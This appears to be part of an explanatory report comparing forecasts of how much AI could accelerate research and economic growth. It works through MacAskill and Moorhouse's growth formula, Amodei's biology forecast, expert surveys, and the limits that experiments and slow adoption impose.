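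New firms could also avoid the problem by building around AI from the start. The larger gains in newer code give this some support, as does electrification, when fast-growing industries that were building new factories used electric motors earlier. A firm that starts with 1% of a market and doubles its share every year would pass half in its sixth year, but displacement is often slower. Amazon began selling books online in 1995, and in 2024 online sales were still about 16% of American retail. A new firm can win customers quickly in software or advertising, but a new hospital or electricity company needs licences, buildings and a lot of money before it can serve anyone.

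Rivalry may also push existing firms to hurry. A manufacturer can't spend ten years reorganising if a competitor has halved its costs. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such races are common, but they think regulation can control them, and they note that the more careful companies have done better in driverless cars. Waymo expanded, while Cruise, which had moved more aggressively, lost its licence in California and then closed its taxi business. Regulation works when accidents are visible and regulators can withdraw a licence, but less well when the harm is slow or hard to trace, as with code that nobody has read. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, though governments may feel the most pressure there to adopt a technology before testing it properly.

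### What would settle the argument

The software data could soon support one side more clearly. The newest agents already help with later stages such as preparing pull requests, so Demirer and colleagues think the gap between code and releases may narrow. If releases and use grew nearly as fast as coding activity, that would suggest people were a temporary bottleneck. If models became far more capable over the next few years while releases rose by only another 10% or 20% and usage stayed flat, Narayanan and Kapoor's view would look much stronger. Gains in old code would be especially informative, because existing organisations make up most of the economy.

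Patel's argument would gain support if firms, including ones that had not used AI before, began giving AI whole jobs within weeks of a new model's release. The argument about new firms would gain support if a few new firms that used AI for most of their work took a large share of an established industry, such as insurance or accounting, within five years. If old firms kept their customers and still needed years to reorganise, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. These results would be weak evidence about hospitals or power grids, which would need to be studied separately.

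For physical technologies, researchers could measure the time from approval or first sale to common use, and compare products launched before and after AI became widely used in the industries that buy them. They would have to compare similar products, for instance by separating drugs that replace an older pill from those that need a new kind of clinic. Recording why each buyer waited would also help. If a utility delays buying a new battery because its staff don't know how to run it, AI could solve that problem quickly, but a utility that is waiting for its current equipment to wear out may be making a sensible decision.

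## How large a speed-up do forecasters expect, and why do they differ?

Published forecasts range from a century of technological progress in less than ten years to US economic growth of 2.5% a year, slightly above most official forecasts. Part of the gap arises because some forecasters are predicting technological progress and others economic growth, and an invention can take decades to affect national output.

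### From AI researchers to a century in a decade

MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse give the most explicit derivation of a large speed-up in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers it would take to do the same thinking. In early 2025, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If both trends continued, the number of copies AI companies could run would grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

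Their forecast covers the decade after parity, when AI does as much research thinking as all human researchers combined. They think parity will probably come within two decades. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing by then and other trends have slowed, so AI research effort grows only fivefold a year, which still multiplies it by about ten million over the decade.

Extra research effort brings diminishing returns for two reasons. People working at the same time duplicate one another's work, and researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard economic formula that includes both effects:

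growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α (alpha) is a constant. They set λ (lambda) at 0.75, so doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.7 times faster. They set β (beta) at 2.4, so each doubling of the level of technology makes progress about five times slower for the same effort. The values come from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues covering 1930 to 2015.

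The amount of extra effort needed for a century in a decade follows in four steps:

1. With effort growing at 4% a year, technology grows at 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. Over a century its level rises about 3.5-fold.
2. To fit that rise into a decade, technology must grow ten times faster. Effort has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5.
3. Discoveries then get harder ten times faster too, so effort must keep growing at 40% a year. Over ten years, that is a further factor of about 29.
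4. Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives about 620.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that if effort rises steadily instead of jumping at the start, it must roughly double every year, growing about a thousandfold in ten years. In their conservative scenario it grows ten-millionfold, which they calculate would bring more than 300 years of progress in the decade.

This margin is so large that the forecast would hold even if the estimated growth of AI were far off. The exponents are a weaker point because they come from a period in which the number of researchers grew about 20-fold, and nobody knows whether they hold for a ten-million-fold increase. Copies of one model may also duplicate each other's ideas more than people do, which would lower λ. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to an effect in the other direction. Average ability tends to fall when a field hires more people, but copies of a model are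 all equally able.

### Their allowance for slow experiments

The calculation so far treats research as pure thinking. Labour accounts for about 70% of American research spending, so in a footnote MacAskill and Moorhouse give thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs, such as laboratory equipment, a weight of 0.3:

S = thinking^0.7 × physical inputs^0.3

If the physical inputs don't grow at all, the same four steps give about 7,400 instead of 620. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the requirement from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. That adjustment is about right for this formula, and the new requirement is still far below ten million.

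But the formula assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment or experiments. Another footnote uses a harsher assumption, credited to the economist Phil Trammell. AI researchers would first do the work that can run in parallel, and the remaining work would increasingly consist of experiments that have to be done one after another. Each tenfold increase in effort would then add the same amount to the rate of progress. A ten-million-fold increase would raise that rate from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, about 13 times the original rate.

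MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their case is then no longer clear. The case is weaker than it looks from the 19.6% growth rate, because technology would grow that fast only at the end of the decade. The whole decade would bring about 70 years of progress, or about 35 if discoveries also get harder at the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse assume elsewhere.

They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, partly because overall progress is an average across fields. Mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy areas could advance enough to bring the total to a century's worth even if medicine made no progress. That would support the overall forecast but do little for patients waiting for a new drug. Their other reasons are more relevant to slow fields. AI could do the equivalent of millions of years of human work planning each experiment and analysing its results.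 It could also free people and money from other tasks to run more experiments.

### Fifty to a hundred years of biology

Amodei makes a narrower forecast, for biology and medicine, including neuroscience. He expects powerful AI to deliver in 5 to 10 years what human scientists would have achieved in 50 to 100. Biologists now make about one major discovery a year, and he thinks many more talented researchers could raise that to ten or more. At ten times the normal rate, 5 to 10 years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress.

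He doubts that AI could do this in one year because some experiments depend on earlier ones. Suppose a treatment needs four rounds of animal experiments that take six months each, and then two attempts at a one-year trial. That takes four years, however many AI researchers work on it. A thousand unrelated treatments could go through the same steps in the same four years. Running more independent projects therefore allows more progress in a decade, but the first results still take as long as the longest chain of dependent steps.

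His list of likely results includes:

- reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases
- reductions of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths
- prevention of Alzheimer's disease
- cures for most mental illness
- a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years.

He says the list is not based on a rigorous method and will almost certainly be wrong in its details. It also includes claims that nobody could confirm in the time allowed, since no one will reach 150 within ten years of taking a new drug.

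The forecast depends heavily on his estimate that a drug could take about a year from start to finish. If each attempt took today's median of 8.3 years from first human trial to approval, the two attempts in the example would take almost 17 years. Biologists might then make a century's worth of discoveries in a decade but have few new treatments by the end of it.

Amodei also assumes much less AI than MacAskill and Moorhouse do. He expects AI to keep improving itself after it passes human experts, but he thinks the extra intelligence will bring diminishing gains because experiments and other outside constraints will increasingly limit progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse get about 300 years of progress from a ten-million-fold increase in thinking. If Amodei is right about the limits, most of that increase would add little progress.

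### What economists and expert panels expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasts and 401 members of the public. The median forecast in every group was that the American economy would grow by 2.5% a year. Typical forecasts from government agencies and private firms are 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

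The 2.5% mostly applies to a future without the kind of AI that Amodei assumes. Economists gave only a 14% chance that the world in 2030 would match a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outperforms all software engineers, runs businesses as well as a very good chief executive, and controls robots that can do nearly all household and industrial tasks.

Assuming that scenario, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year in 2050, with an 80% chance that it would be between 1% and 7%. The economy would then be about 25% larger in 2050 than at 2.5% growth. That is a large gain, but far smaller than a century of progress in a decade would bring. The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey, lists the reasons economists gave in its summary of the results. Economists expected firms to take a long time to reorganise, as they did with electricity. They also mentioned the years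 it takes to build power stations, data centres and robot factories, and the drag from ageing populations and trade wars. Some pointed out that no developed economy has sustained growth of 10% or more. That is true, but it is weak evidence about a world with a new kind of worker.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026) reports the panel's answers from June and July 2026. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades, and sees a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. They expect American life expectancy, now 79, to reach 95 in 2100 with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress.

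*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in the panel's first surveys, the experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that by the spring, panel members expected a larger impact from AI in general than they had nine months earlier.

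A computer can check a proof, so AI could solve an open mathematical problem years before it had much effect on life expectancy or economic growth, which depend on hospitals, factories and buyers.

### Inventions, treatments and output

The table sets these forecasts beside two from earlier sections, by Hadshar and Davidson and by Narayanan and Kapoor.

| Forecast | Date | Quantity predicted | AI assumed | Main limiting factor |
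|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 2024 | Discoveries and tested treatments in biology: 50–100 years' worth in 5–10 years | Millions of copies, each better than top human experts | Experiments that must follow one another |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 2025 | New ideas and technologies of all kinds: a century's worth in under 10 years | Equal to all human researchers, then growing at least fivefold a year | Duplicated work, harder discoveries, physical experiments |
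| Hadshar and Davidson | 2025 | Physical output: robots and factories double in about a year | AI does all the thinking and robots all the physical work | How fast factories can build more factories |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | 2025 | Technology in use: AI transforms the economy over decades | Methods may improve quickly | Safety and slow-changing organisations |
| Karger and colleagues (economists) | 2026 | American output: 3.5% growth a year in 2050 | Better than people at most work by 2030, with capable robots | Slow adoption, construction, ageing populations |
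| Forecasting Research Institute (expert panel) | 2026 | Output of advanced economies: 5% growth a year in 2050 | Rapid progress by 2030 | For health gains, poverty and weak health systems |

Several of these forecasts could be right together, because growth depends on how quickly people adopt new technologies as well as how quickly AI invents them. Suppose AI invents a century's worth of technology in the 2030s, enough to raise productivity about 3.5-fold once everyone uses it. If people adopted it over ten years, productivity would grow by about 12.5% a year instead of the usual 1.25%, and an economy that now grows by 2% a year would grow by about 13%. If adoption took 20 years, growth would be about 7%, the top of the economists' range. If it took 40 years, growth would be about 4%, which is good but unremarkable and falls between the economists' 3.5% and the panel's 5%.

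MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast mixes two of these quantities. They define technological progress broadly, as new inventions, scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances. But the numbers in their formula come from productivity data, and productivity improves only when people use an invention. They say progress might lag a few years behind research, which would delay the accelerated decade but not prevent it. The lag could be much longer if new inventions spread as slowly as the ones Gross and colleagues studied.

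Measures of economic output can also leave out real benefits. As farming became more productive, people spent the savings on other things, so farming now makes up less than 1% of the American economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts estimated that American chatbot users would want about $450 on average to give up AI for a month in 2026. If they pay nothing for it, that benefit doesn't show up as spending on AI.

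The forecasters do seem to disagree about the technology itself when they predict life expectancy. The panel's figure for 2100 is based on death rates in a single year, so it reflects a new treatment only once people use it. But by 2100, Americans would have had more than half a century to start using drugs invented in the 2030s. If those drugs let people live to 150, the panel's 95 would be far too low.

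### Changing one assumption

The remaining disagreements about research itself are over how well thinking can replace physical work, how many steps must happen in sequence, and how quickly people can expand physical inputs. The calculation below keeps MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation and their conservative scenario, in which AI research effort grows fivefold a year for ten years, and changes only how thinking and physical inputs combine.

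Their formula multiplies the two, so any amount of extra thinking helps. Jones's formula with θ at −1 treats them as complements:

S = 1 / (0.7/thinking + 0.3/physical inputs)

If thinking becomes unlimited and the physical inputs stay the same, S can rise at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3-fold.

| Assumption | Years of normal progress in the decade |
|---|---|
| Only thinking matters | 280 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula, with fixed physical inputs | 170 |
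| Jones's formula, with fixed physical inputs | 18 |
| Jones's formula, with simulation replacing half of the physical work | 25 |
| Jones's formula, with simulation replacing 90% of the physical work | 49 |
| Jones's formula, with physical inputs doubling every two years | 50 |
| Jones's formula, with physical inputs doubling every year | 110 |

The top figure is slightly below the 300 years that MacAskill and Moorhouse report because it is based on smooth growth. Switching from their formula to Jones's, with the same AI, cuts the result from 170 years to 18. Under Jones's formula with fixed physical inputs, AI growth of 25-fold a year instead of fivefold would add only about a year.

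The 18-year estimate is uncertain because Jones's value for θ rests on indirect evidence from human researchers. Still, it shows that the large margin in MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast allows for slower AI growth but not for a stricter bottleneck. How well thinking can replace experiments matters more to the result than how fast AI grows, but it has been studied far less.

Replacing half of the physical work with simulation raises the total only from 18 years to 25, because the other half soon becomes the limit. Simulation would have to replace about 90% of the physical work to bring the total near 50 years, which is plausible in computer science but much harder in medicine.

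Multiplying the physical inputs helps more. If the number of laboratories, instruments and robots to operate them doubled every year, the decade would bring more than a century of progress even under Jones's formula. This supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's reply that people would invest heavily in equipment and automation once these became the bottleneck. But their forecast then depends on industry expanding about as fast as Hadshar and Davidson describe, from the start of the decade. If the expansion began five years in, the first half of the decade would bring much less progress.

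More laboratories don't shorten an experiment that has to run for a year, and the table doesn't include that delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse try to include it with the harsher assumption in their footnote, which gives between 35 and 70 years. The right figure probably varies a lot between fields. Many battery tests take weeks and can run side by side, while a trial of an anti-ageing drug may have to run for years before researchers know what to try next.

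Institutions affect how soon new technologies reach people. In 2023 about 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS or malaria, which existing drugs can treat. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects 500,000 such deaths in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. Many forecasters doubted that new AI-discovered treatments would be the main cause of a near-term fall in deaths, because people die of these diseases largely for lack of money and working clinics.

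Amodei is more hopeful and thinks perhaps half of the health benefits from AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He is less confident about economic growth, and calls 20% a year in developing countries a dream scenario. The panel's median forecast for those countries under rapid progress is close to 6%. Amodei's better argument is that some inventions depend less on institutions. Patients need malaria drugs every time they catch the disease, but a single-dose vaccine would let a health service with few clinics protect far more people.
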